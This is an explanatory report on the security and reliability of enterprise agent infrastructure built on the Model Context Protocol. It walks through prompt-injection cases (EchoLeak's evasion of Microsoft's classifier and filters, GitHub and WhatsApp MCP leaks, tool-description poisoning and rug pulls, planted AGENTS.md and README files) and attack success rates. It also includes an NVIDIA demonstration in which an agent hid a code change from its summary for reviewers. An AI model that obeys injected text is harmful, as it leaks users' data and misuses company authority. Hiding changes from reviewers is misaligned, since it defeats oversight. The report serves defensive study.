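# Security and reliability of the infrastructure that connects enterprise AI agents to tools, data and other agents

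## What is agent infrastructure, and how does a request pass through it?

Agent infrastructure is the software that connects a language model to a company's systems. A language model on its own only produces text, so a company that wants it to do work, such as answering a customer or correcting a database entry, runs it in a loop. The model reads the situation and names an action, ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model as text, and the model then chooses again. An agent is a model that runs in such a loop. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that searches a mailbox or issues a refund.

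Most of what follows concerns one standard for making those calls, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024 and a foundation under the Linux Foundation now maintains. Before MCP, developers tended to write a separate connector for each pair of AI product and data source, which can mean M × N connectors for M products and N sources. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the protocol's risks, says MCP removes this bottleneck. With a common message format, each product and each source needs only one connector.

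### The parts

The AI application, which MCP's documents call the "host", is the program that runs the loop. It might be a chat assistant, a coding tool or a company's own helpdesk software. It keeps the conversation, sends it to the model, checks the model's output for tool calls and decides whether to allow them. For each outside system, the application creates an MCP client, a component that exchanges messages with exactly one MCP server, the program that offers that system's tools. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the full conversation stays with the application and that a server should have access to neither the whole conversation nor the other servers. This protects privacy, but it also means that a payments server receives an order number and an amount without the complaint that led to them, so it cannot check whether the complaint justified the refund.

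Companies usually put more software around this core. An orchestration layer splits a job into steps, assigns them to agents and tools, and carries results between them; in a small deployment, the application's own loop does this. An identity system issues access tokens, which are strings that prove to a service that the holder may perform certain actions. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes an MCP extension that lets the company's identity provider, the service staff already use to log in, decide who can reach which MCP server. A gateway is a checkpoint that all tool calls pass through, where the company can authorise, limit and record them. Each of these programs may keep its own logs. MCP reserves a field for a trace identifier that travels with a request, so that an investigator can later match the gateway's log entry for a refund with the payments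 server's.

### A refund, message by message

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-support agent. A customer writes that the kettle in order A-1042 arrived cracked and asks for a €48 refund. The agent has access to three MCP servers, one each for the helpdesk, the order database and the payment system. The shop's identity system has issued the agent a separate token for each server.

Before the agent can use any tool, the application has to find out which tools exist. Each client sends its server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema of the expected arguments. The application adds these to the model's context, which is all the text the model reads when producing its next output. The model chooses among tools largely by their descriptions. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server to tailor the list to the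 caller's authorisation, so the server can leave a refund tool off the list for an agent whose token doesn't permit refunds.

The work on the ticket then runs as follows, with every call to a server passing through the gateway.

| Step | Who sends what | What the model sees | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The application sends the model the shop's instructions, the tool descriptions and the task "handle ticket 5812" | All of it | The application's key for the model service |
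| 2 | The model names `read_ticket`; the client sends the call to the helpdesk server | The customer's message, word for word | Helpdesk token |
| 3 | The model names `get_order`; the client sends the call to the orders server | Items, price, delivery date | Orders token (read only) |
| 4 | The model names `issue_refund`; the client sends the call to the payments server, which answers with a question: refund €48.00? | Nothing; the application shows the question to an employee | Payments token |
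| 5 | The client repeats the call with the employee's answer attached | The server's report that the refund went through | Payments token |
| 6 | The model names `reply_to_ticket`; the client sends the call to the helpdesk server | The server's report that the reply went out | Helpdesk token |

The model never contacts a server and never sees a token. It produces a tool name and some arguments, and the client turns these into a network request. In step 4 that request looks roughly like this, in the format that Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) sets out:

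```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: payments.example.com
Authorization: Bearer PAYMENTS_TOKEN
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_refund
Mcp-Param-Amount-Cents: 4800

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": {
      "order_id": "A-1042",
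      "amount_cents": 4800
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "support-agent",
        "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
        "elicitation": {}
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The part in braces is the call, and the lines above it are headers, which programs along the way can read without opening the body. Several headers repeat what the body contains so that the gateway can identify the call as a refund from `Mcp-Name` and apply the shop's rule for refunds. The amount appears in a header only because, in this example, the payments server's developers used the protocol's option to mark that argument for copying. A gateway could then stop any refund above, say, €100. Without a further check, a client could evade this limit by putting one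 amount in the header and another in the body, so a server that processes the body must compare the two and reject the request if they differ.

The `Authorization` line carries the token and is the only line here that proves anything about the sender. The name "support-agent" further down is a label the client gives itself. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that the protocol does not verify this name and that developers should not base security decisions on it. A server that runs as a local program on the same machine instead takes its credentials from its environment, for example from a settings file, and no token travels with the call.

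The `elicitation` entry indicates that the client can show a person a question from a server, which makes the confirmation in steps 4 and 5 possible. The payments server returns a result of type `input_required` and does not keep the connection open while the employee decides. The client later sends the original call again, under a new `id`, with the answer included. This exchange bypasses the model, so text in the ticket cannot answer the question for the employee. The shop chooses whether to require this confirmation. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, there "SHOULD" always be a human able to deny tool calls, but "should" in a standard marks a recommendation, so an agent that issues refunds with nobody watching can still conform to the protocol.

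### Self-contained requests

Until July 2026, a client had to open a session before it could call anything. It sent an `initialize` message, the two sides exchanged protocol versions and capabilities, and the server could return a session identifier for the client to attach to every later request. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, traces this design to MCP's first setting, in which one desktop application connected to one program on the same computer. The design suited large companies poorly because a busy service runs many copies of a server behind a load balancer, which spreads traffic among them, and only the copy that had opened a session had a record of it. Operators had to route each client's requests back to the same copy or build a session store that all the copies shared.

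The revision of 28 July 2026 removed the opening exchange and the session identifier (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities in its `_meta` block, and a server must reject a request that lacks them. A client can call `server/discover` to find out in advance what a server supports, but it doesn't have to. As a result of the revision, any copy of a server can take any request without shared storage, according to the maintainers' release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

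Some tasks still need memory from one call to the next. If the shop's refunds took two stages, the payments server would return an identifier from the first call, such as `refund_81c`, and the model would pass it back as an ordinary argument in the second. Session state used to be hidden from the model, but these identifiers pass through its text, so it can mix up two of them or pick up one that somebody planted. The specification's guidance is to treat such an identifier as "a name, not a capability", meaning that knowing it should not be enough to use it. The server should check the caller's authorisation on every call.

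Security research from before the summer of 2026 describes the older protocol. For example, the survey by Gaire and colleagues lists stateful sessions among the features that set MCP apart from ordinary web interfaces. Its findings about what models do with the text they read still apply to the new version, but any that depend on session identifiers apply only to systems still running the old one.

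### Skills and agent-to-agent protocols

A tool description tells the model what a tool does, which is often too little to do a job well. A skill provides further guidance in a folder of instructions, examples and scripts for one kind of task, which the agent loads only when such a task comes up. The shop might write a refund skill that explains when to ask for a photograph of the damage. Since autumn 2026, MCP servers can supply skills along with their tools, though this feature is still in beta. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) lists as advantages that these skills update with the server and that users don't have to install them separately. This also means that whoever runs the server can change the agent's working instructions without anyone at the shop doing anything.

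MCP connects an agent to tools, while other protocols connect agents to each other. The best known of these is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025. Under A2A, an agent publishes a short machine-readable description of what it can do, which other agents read before sending it a task. The shop's support agent could send a claim for a damaged parcel to a courier company's claims agent without either company giving the other access to its internal tools. Gaire and colleagues treat the two protocols as complementary, with MCP as the lower layer that executes tools and A2A as the layer for coordination.

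### How much companies use it

The newest figures, from MCP lead maintainers Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, show more than 700 million downloads of the protocol's software development kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. Developers use these code libraries to build clients and servers. Total downloads have passed 5 billion.

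Download counts don't measure deployments, because automated build systems fetch the same library again each time they run. One busy team can account for thousands of downloads, while a server installed once and left running for a year accounts for one. The closest figure to a count of deployments is a year old. *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) reported 10,000 active servers and 97 million monthly downloads. Measures of use have also risen steeply. ChatGPT users' tool calls through MCP reached 98 times their January level by August 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). However, the foundation gives no absolute number, and a single question to an assistant can trigger several calls. None of these figures shows how many companies let agents take actions as consequential as moving money.

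### One stream of text

By step 4 of the refund, the model's context contains the shop's instructions, the tool descriptions, a message from a customer who is a stranger to the shop, and the order record. An application can mark where each begins and ends, but the marks are also text. The model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts what comes next from the whole sequence.

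SQL injection is a similar problem that older software has largely solved. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. The fix is to send the application's command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this fix can't be applied to language models, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can reduce the risk by training a model to prioritize its operator's instructions or by labelling outside text as data, but neither method guarantees that the model won't follow a stranger's instructions.

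Prompt injection exploits this by putting instructions in text the agent reads, so that the agent follows them instead of its user's. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the application. In the support example, the ticket is the obvious place to put such instructions, since anyone can write one.

This is dangerous because the agent has a token for the payment system, so it can do things the customer can't. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with less authority tricks it into using its authority on their behalf. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 account of an incident at a company that sold computer time. The company's compiler, a program that translates source code, let users name a file for debugging output. Users could not write to the company's billing file,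 but the compiler could. According to University of Texas lecture slides on *The Confused Deputy*, a user named the billing file as the place for the output. The system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

Hardy's compiler had both its own authority and the user's, and its programmers could have fixed it by making it use the user's authority whenever it opened a file the user had named. An agent, however, chooses a tool call based on everything in its context at once, and no dependable method can identify which sentence led to the choice. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He advises assuming that an attacker who gets text in front of the model can use every tool the model can, and deciding which tools to connect on that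 basis. By that standard, the shop should ask what a hostile customer could do with `issue_refund`, however well the agent behaves on ordinary tickets.

### Failures with and without an attacker

The shop can also send money by mistake. The model may misplace a decimal point and request a refund of 48,000 cents. Or the connection may break after the payments server has sent the money but before its response arrives. Under the July 2026 rules, the client resends a lost call as a new request with a new `id`. The payments server may then process it as a second refund, unless the tool's developers included an identifier that lets the server recognise the repeat.

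A failure is a security failure if someone causes it on purpose, and a reliability failure otherwise. Gaire and colleagues make the same distinction but use the terms "security" and "safety". The distinction matters because the two kinds of failure call for different evidence. If an agent gets one refund in a thousand wrong by accident, the shop can estimate its yearly loss and perhaps accept it. That error rate is of little use for predicting losses from an attacker, who looks for one wording that works and then uses it on every ticket.

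Security and reliability failures can overlap. Gaire and colleagues describe a planted document that misleads a model into treating the deletion of a database as permitted. They also describe a model that makes up a tool's parameters and so sends confidential data to a public log, with no attacker involved. Some defences work regardless of the cause. A gateway that stops refunds above €100 blocks an excessive refund whether it results from a misplaced decimal point or a fraudulent ticket, though it would let through a thousand fraudulent refunds of €99 each.

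## How can text that an agent reads turn its tools against the company?

An attacker can leave instructions for an agent in a customer's ticket, in the results that tools return, or in the descriptions that servers attach to their tools. An attacker can also target the instruction files that coding agents read from disk. Each route requires different access, and the agent misuses different rights.

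| Route | What the attacker must control | Authority the agent misuses |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and messages | Text the agent will read, such as an email, a ticket or a public web page | The access that the user or company has given the agent |
| Tool results | A server the agent uses, or the data behind it | The agent's tokens for its other servers |
| Tool descriptions | A server on the agent's list, even if the agent never calls it | The agent's tokens for its other servers, and its view of the conversation |
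| Instruction files | A file in a folder where someone starts the agent | The user's own rights on the computer, including saved logins |

Documents and tool results overlap, since an agent usually receives an email as the output of a mailbox tool. The table separates them by whether the server is malicious. A mailbox server that isn't malicious still passes on whatever strangers have written, while a malicious server can fabricate output to target the other systems the agent can reach.

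### Documents and messages

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. Researchers at Aim Security discovered it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like ordinary business correspondence. Later, the employee asks Copilot a work question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material. Copilot follows instructions in the email and writes confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program automatically fetches the image, which sends the details to the attacker's server without the employee clicking on anything.

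Microsoft had three defences along this path. A classifier looked for injected instructions in incoming text, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and the program loaded images only from approved addresses. The email's wording got past the classifier, and the filter missed one way of writing a link. One of the approved addresses belonged to a Microsoft service that fetched outside pages on request. None of these defences limited what Copilot could read, so once all three failed, the attacker could reach everything the employee could open.

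EchoLeak was a demonstration against a live product. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before publication, and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to take data from a production system, which is a strong description of a test that ended in a private report. The software developer Willison (2025) describes it as an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. He calls the underlying problem the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Copilot could not send emails by itself, so a company that checked only for tools that send messages would have missed how data could leave.

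Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how a planted bug report can make an agent publish private data. GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private, and by default anyone can file a bug report, called an issue, on a public one. The researchers planted instructions in an issue on a test account's public repository. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look through the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched data from the owner's private repositories and published it in a proposed code change on the public one. The leaked data included the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

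The attacker in this case needs only a GitHub account, and the agent misuses its access to the owner's private repositories. The GitHub server worked as its developers intended, so patching it would not remove the problem. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, which would have given a careful owner a chance to stop the leak. Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, says many users choose "Always Allow" instead. It recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session.

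In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning its MCP server's tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as passwords and access tokens. This blocks one damaging kind of leak, but a scanner that looks for credentials would presumably miss other private data, such as salaries.

### Tool descriptions

In tool poisoning, the attacker puts instructions in a tool's description. The model reads the description of every tool on its list, so a poisoned description can influence the model even if the agent never uses that tool.

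Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration with two servers. One was a trusted server that let the agent read and send WhatsApp messages. The researchers ran the other, which offered a tool for fetching a fact of the day. A user who inspected that tool on installation would have found a harmless description and approved it. The second time the researchers' server started, it supplied a new description with instructions to use the WhatsApp server's tool to send messages to a different number and attach the user's chat history. When the user next asked the agent to send a message, the agent followed these instructions.

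The agent did not have to call the hostile server, because the data left through WhatsApp. Invariant Labs points out that running the hostile server in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks a program can reach, would not have helped, because the server only supplied text. For the support agent in the previous section, a poisoned description from even the least important server could change how the agent issues refunds.

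A change of this kind to a tool's description after approval is called a rug pull. It worked because the clients that showed users the description did so only at first and didn't notify them of later changes. The server could also limit the new description to certain users or a short period, which would make the attack hard to trace. A client could counter this by keeping a copy of the approved description and asking for approval again whenever the server sends a different one. This defense would still depend on the user noticing what was wrong with the new text.

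A poisoned tool description can also steal a user's conversation. Servers don't receive the full conversation, but the model can send it to them as a tool's argument. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) demonstrates this with a description that makes the model forward everything said so far once the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". An attacker could choose a rarer trigger, such as text that looks like a password or an account number, to collect only conversations likely to contain sensitive data.

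Invariant Labs repeated the WhatsApp attack without a hostile server. The researchers put the instructions in a WhatsApp message to the user, which the agent read when it listed the user's chats. The original text failed, but a version adapted to look like part of the tool's output made the agent leak the user's contacts. Invariant Labs suggests that models may give tool results less weight than tool descriptions, partly because developers train them to rank some sources of instructions above others. If so, running a hostile server would give an attacker an advantage, but having the user's phone number may be enough.

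### Instruction files on disk

Many coding agents look for an instruction file when they start work in a folder. Developers use these files to explain how to build and test a project, and the agents treat the contents as orders. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* that OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and other agents share a format called `AGENTS.md`. Anthropic's Claude Code uses its own `CLAUDE.md`, but since September 2026 it has read `AGENTS.md` when there is no `CLAUDE.md`.

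Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, reports a real attack attempt through such a file. The company sells agent-monitoring software, which stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a known malicious package, before any code ran. The researchers traced the instruction to an `AGENTS.md` file in the Downloads folder, where someone had started the agent. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, and nobody knew how it had got there.

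Forever Security suggests that a website put the file there. A web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click and choose the file's name and contents. Operating systems block a downloaded program until the user approves it, but they don't block plain text. The researchers built a web page that saved a file this way, so the explanation is plausible, but that doesn't prove it is what happened to the customer.

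In *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, Markovic (2026) reports that Codex followed the instructions in the attacker's file in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these runs replaced the attacker's package with a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. Codex also changed its own settings for the whole computer, so later sessions in other folders would run the attacker's command too.

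Claude Code was harder to fool, and the researchers had to write a different file for it, which presented a settings change as part of a company's internal gateway. The change redirected Claude Code's requests, which carry the user's login token, to a server the researchers controlled. Claude Code made the change in about half the attempts. The two products' figures aren't directly comparable because the attacks and their consequences were different.

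Forever Security seems to overstate its case when it argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. According to Markovic, Codex follows an `AGENTS.md` only in a folder it trusts, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. An agent's developer could prevent folders that websites can write to from becoming trusted, though this would not help with files that arrive by other means.

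In a demonstration, researchers at NVIDIA built a compromised code library that checked whether it was running inside Codex and, if so, wrote its own `AGENTS.md`. The agent then added a five-minute delay to the program it was working on and left the change out of its summary for reviewers. OpenAI replied that this did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised library. An attacker whose library is already running can do plenty of harm without an agent, but here the harmful change arrived as part of the agent's own work, and a reviewer who relied on the summary would see no sign of it.

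Ordinary documentation can have the same effect as an instruction file. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute demonstrated an attack on agents that companies use for defence. When asked to check an untrusted software project for security problems, the agents ran the attacker's code because of instructions in the project's README, the introductory text that nearly every project has. The Hacker News (2026) notes that earlier attacks mostly used configuration files, which make Claude Code ask users whether they trust the folder, and that a README triggers no such question. Anthropic had released three patches for attacks through configuration files in the preceding six months, but none of them stopped this attack. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes separate tests in which hidden README instructions led agents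 to send out sensitive data in up to 85% of cases.

### How often test attacks succeed

Two studies from early 2026 try to measure how often these attacks work. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven MCP clients in November 2025. The researchers connected each client to a server with poisoned tool descriptions, then made a harmless request, such as adding two numbers. The four attacks tried to make the agent read sensitive files, log the user's activity, create a deceptive link, and download and run a script. In the results, "unsafe" means that the attack succeeded undetected, and "partial" means that it ran with warnings or limits.

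| Client | Model | Read files | Log activity | Deceptive link | Run script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Several, default setting | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
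| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

Huang and colleagues summarise this as success rates from 0% for Claude Desktop to 100% for Cursor. Each rate is based on four tests and excludes partial successes. Claude Desktop had one partial success, and Langflow, which had three, also scores 0% by the same count. Some of the individual results are also weaker than they look. Cursor and Cline ran the script because the user explicitly told them to, not because they obeyed a hidden description. Gemini CLI and Claude Code were safe from the deceptive link because they run in a text terminal, where the researchers found that such a link could not appear.

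The clients that Huang and colleagues compared differed in their models more than the study acknowledges. They say that all except Gemini CLI ran the same model, but their list of set-ups shows that Langflow used an older Claude model and Cursor chose among several. Cursor failed every test, and the study can't separate the effect of its design from that of its models. The study does show that, in the versions tested, five of the seven clients did not check tool descriptions at all and the other two did so only partially. Much of the protection came from the model declining to follow the text.

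The other, larger study, *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), tested whether MCP itself makes attacks easier. Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios on three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They adapted 710 scenarios from two existing test collections and wrote 137 to exploit MCP in particular. The agents used five MCP servers, covering files, code repositories, a database and Slack, plus a hostile one built for the tests. For comparison, Maloyan and Namiot also gave the agents equivalent tools through direct function calls, without MCP.

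They then repeated the tests with AttestMCP, their proposed extension to the protocol. It requires servers to prove with signed certificates which capabilities they may use. It also authenticates every message, labels prompts that come from a server, and asks for the user's approval before data moves between servers.

| Attack | Direct calls | MCP | MCP with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a document | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
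| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| One server redirecting the use of another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Prompt sent by a server through "sampling" | No equivalent | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

Sampling is an MCP feature that lets a server ask the application's model to generate text. In the December 2024 version that Maloyan and Namiot studied, the server could submit its prompt in the same format as a user's message. None of the three applications they examined showed the user any difference between the two.

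The success rate of attacks also rose with the number of servers, from 47.8% with a single hostile server to 78.3% with five servers, one of them hostile. Instructing the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation helped only a little, lowering the success rate of attacks across servers from 61.3% to 47.2%.

The doubling from 26.4% to 52.8% is hard to interpret. Maloyan and Namiot report that the tools, the hostile text and the prompting were the same in both conditions. A model reads text and can't directly observe the protocol that delivered it, so it isn't clear why a planted document should succeed about 50% more often under MCP. The MCP versions of the tools may have presented their results to the model differently, in which case another implementation might show a smaller gap. The finding about sampling is easier to explain, because direct calls have no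 sampling feature.

Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that the 12.4% figure depends on users reading every authorisation request carefully. They did not test attacks designed to get around AttestMCP. In their main results, attacks across servers succeed 8.7% of the time under AttestMCP, but that figure is for a strict setting that blocks all data transfers between servers. Agents in that setting completed only 61.8% of their ordinary tasks, compared with 94.2% under standard MCP. AttestMCP's default, which asks the user before data crosses between servers, let agents complete 87.4% of their tasks but left the attack success rate at 31.7%. A company using the default should therefore not expect the 8.7% rate. Most of the attacks that still succeeded relied on documents that the agent had good reason to read, and Maloyan and Namiot say that no change to the protocol can solve that problem.

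Neither study measures how likely a company is to be attacked. Every test begins with the hostile text or server already in place, so a rate of 52.8% means that about half of the attacks tested worked once they had reached the models tested. A different mix of scenarios would produce a different rate. How often hostile text reaches a real company depends on who wants to attack it and what its staff install. Maloyan and Namiot report that 73% of 127 guides to installing MCP servers told users to run code directly from GitHub without checking its integrity. A hostile server could get in this way, but the figure doesn't measure how many attackers use this route.

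### Have better models reduced the problem?

Newer models seem to resist crude attacks better. Huang and colleagues cite MCPTox, an earlier benchmark that tested 20 models with 1,312 poisoned tool descriptions. Attacks on o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, succeeded 72.8% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases. By November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was declining several of the attacks in the seven-client comparison, including attempts to read password files. The two tests differ too much to give a rate of improvement.

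The October 2026 results show how much of the problem remained a year later. Claude Code resisted the kind of file that worked on Codex, so the researchers wrote another, which succeeded about half the time. A success rate measured on a fixed set of old attacks doesn't account for this kind of adaptation. Attackers can also try many times. If a planted ticket had only a 1% chance of working and each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent 100 tickets would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses one ticket will probably refuse a near copy, but an attacker can keep varying the text if a helpdesk accepts tickets from anyone.

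A company also can't assume that the model it chose will handle every request. Anthropic's Claude Fable models have safeguards that pass some requests to a different model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in the evaluations Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 ran on that fallback model. These evaluations may have covered attacks other than prompt injection. Still, an attacker who can get a request rerouted needs to defeat only the weaker model.

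Better resistance to strangers' text may not protect an agent from malicious instruction files. An agent is supposed to ignore orders in a customer's email, so a model that gets better at recognising such orders becomes safer, but the agent is supposed to follow `AGENTS.md`. A more capable model may detect a dangerous-looking instruction in that file. However, if an attacker asks for something a real developer might also want, such as installing a package or changing a network setting, the text may contain nothing that reveals who wrote it.

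## What is wrong with the software that connects agents to tools?

The attacks in the previous section mostly exploited software that was working as its developers intended. The software that connects agents to tools also has ordinary defects, and an attacker who finds one may not need to mislead a model. Some tools pass unchecked input to a command line, and some servers accept requests from anyone. There are also packages that contain malicious code from the start or acquire it in an update.

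### Unchecked input

A tool usually passes its arguments to something more powerful, such as a command line, a file system or a database. If an argument can change the command itself, anyone who controls the argument can control what the command does. Programmers have dealt with this problem for decades, but with agents, a model now writes the arguments, often after reading text from strangers.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collects 53 reported flaws in 45 open-source MCP servers, found by searching the US National Vulnerability Database up to February 2026 and the bug reports of 100 popular servers.

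| Flaw | What an attacker can do | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | Run commands on the server's computer | 27 |
| Path traversal | Reach files outside the folder the tool should stay in | 9 |
| Unauthorised access | Use functions without permission | 6 |
| DNS rebinding | Reach a local server through a web page in the user's browser | 4 |
| Server-side request forgery | Make the server fetch addresses that outsiders can't reach | 3 |
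| Code injection | Run program code inside the server | 2 |
| SQL injection | Change a database query | 2 |

In 43 of the 53 cases, unchecked input reached a sensitive operation. The table counts reported flaws, so it may overstate how common it is to find flaws that are easy to look for, such as command injection.

One of the flaws was in Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to plain text. Its tool checked only that the web address wasn't empty, so an attacker could have the agent fetch pages from inside the company's own network. The developers then blocked private addresses, but a user pointed out known ways around the new check. Shi and colleagues found that 4 of the 41 fixes they examined left the flaw exploitable. On average, fixes changed 204 lines of code and arrived 37 days after the first public report, which gave attackers time to use the flaw. Unfixed flaws had been public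 for 92 days on average when the study ended.

Some servers will never get a fix. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that coding agents install abandoned servers that appear in their training data, including some with high-severity flaws. The official example servers are also a poor choice for a company. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* describes them as educational examples, "not as production-ready solutions".

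### Harmless tools that are unsafe together

A server can be unsafe even if each of its tools looks fine. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with a tool called `execute_command`, which runs commands but refuses any that contain a forbidden word, such as the command to delete files. Another tool, `write_file`, saves text to disk. An attacker can use `write_file` to save a script containing the forbidden command and then run the script with `execute_command`. The filter allows this because it checks the instruction to run the script but not the script's contents.

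In another of their examples, an agent uses a server that controls a web browser. The agent opens an attacker's page, clicks its button for choosing a file, and uploads a private file from the user's computer. People do all three things in browsers every day, so it is hard to say which tool has the bug. When Zha and colleagues reported the problem to the vendor of a widely used browser server, the vendor first judged it out of scope. About two weeks later, the vendor fixed it by changing how the server handles upload paths.

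Conventional code scanners miss these combinations because they trace calls between functions. `write_file` and `execute_command` never call each other. The model or the user decides to run one after the other, and that decision isn't in the code.

A reviewer therefore has to consider pairs of tools, and the order matters, since writing a script and then running it is dangerous in a way that the reverse isn't. A server with *n* tools has *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, which is 72 for nine tools, about the average in the study, and 2,450 for 50. If an agent uses five servers with nine tools each, there are 360 ordered pairs within servers, but 1,980 in total if a tool on one server can feed a tool on another. Chains of three or more tools add further combinations.

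Zha and colleagues built SCAN-MCP, a program that does this checking automatically within single servers. Between April and July 2025, they collected 17,972 candidate projects from GitHub and four MCP marketplaces. After removing broken links, duplicates and projects without tools, they had 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools.

SCAN-MCP first finds the code behind each tool. A language model then labels the places where outside input enters that code and the operations that could do harm. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, the model judges whether the first could supply something the second uses or make the second possible. Fixed rules keep only chains of at most four tools that start with untrusted input and end in a harmful operation. For each remaining tool or chain, the model sketches an attack and predicts a visible effect, such as a new file appearing. Each sketch counts as one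 report.

Having a model judge a pair of tools cost about $0.0004, so judging all 2,450 pairs on a 50-tool server would cost about a dollar. Confirming a report takes more work because a person has to set up the server in an isolated machine and try the attack. Zha and colleagues did this for 100 servers, chosen at random in proportion to their sources and programming languages.

| | Reports, all servers | Reports, 100-server sample | Confirmed by hand |
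|---|---|---|---|
| Single tool | 18,701 | 130 | 105 (81%) |
| Chain of tools | 8,422 | 20 | 19 (95%) |
| Total | 27,123 | 150 | 124 (83%) |

The researchers also tried the last tool in each of the 19 confirmed chains on its own. The harmful effect never occurred, which is good evidence that the danger came from the combination of tools. However, all 19 chains came from just nine servers, so little can be inferred from them about how common such combinations are.

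On the same sample, Semgrep, a conventional code scanner, produced 141 reports. The researchers could confirm 27 of them, and none involved a chain. A language model that read the code without SCAN-MCP's other steps produced 126 reports, of which the researchers could confirm 64, including six chains.

The sample does not support an estimate of some 22,000 vulnerabilities in these servers (83% of 27,123), because it differs from the full collection. It produced 1.5 reports per server, compared with 2.7 overall, and chains made up 13% of its reports, compared with 31%. Servers with 50 or more tools account for almost a third of all chain reports but none of those in the sample. Several reports may also describe the same defect.

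"Confirmed" also has a narrow meaning here, that the predicted effect occurred in a test machine. Some servers exist to run commands, and whether that is a vulnerability depends on who can reach them and what text the agent reads. The standard version of SCAN-MCP also misses real problems. When the researchers turned off its filters, they confirmed 44 more findings on the same 100 servers. Zha and colleagues describe their totals as a signal of risk, not an estimate of how common vulnerabilities are. The servers are from mid-2025, and their developers may have fixed or abandoned many of them since.

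### Warnings in tool descriptions

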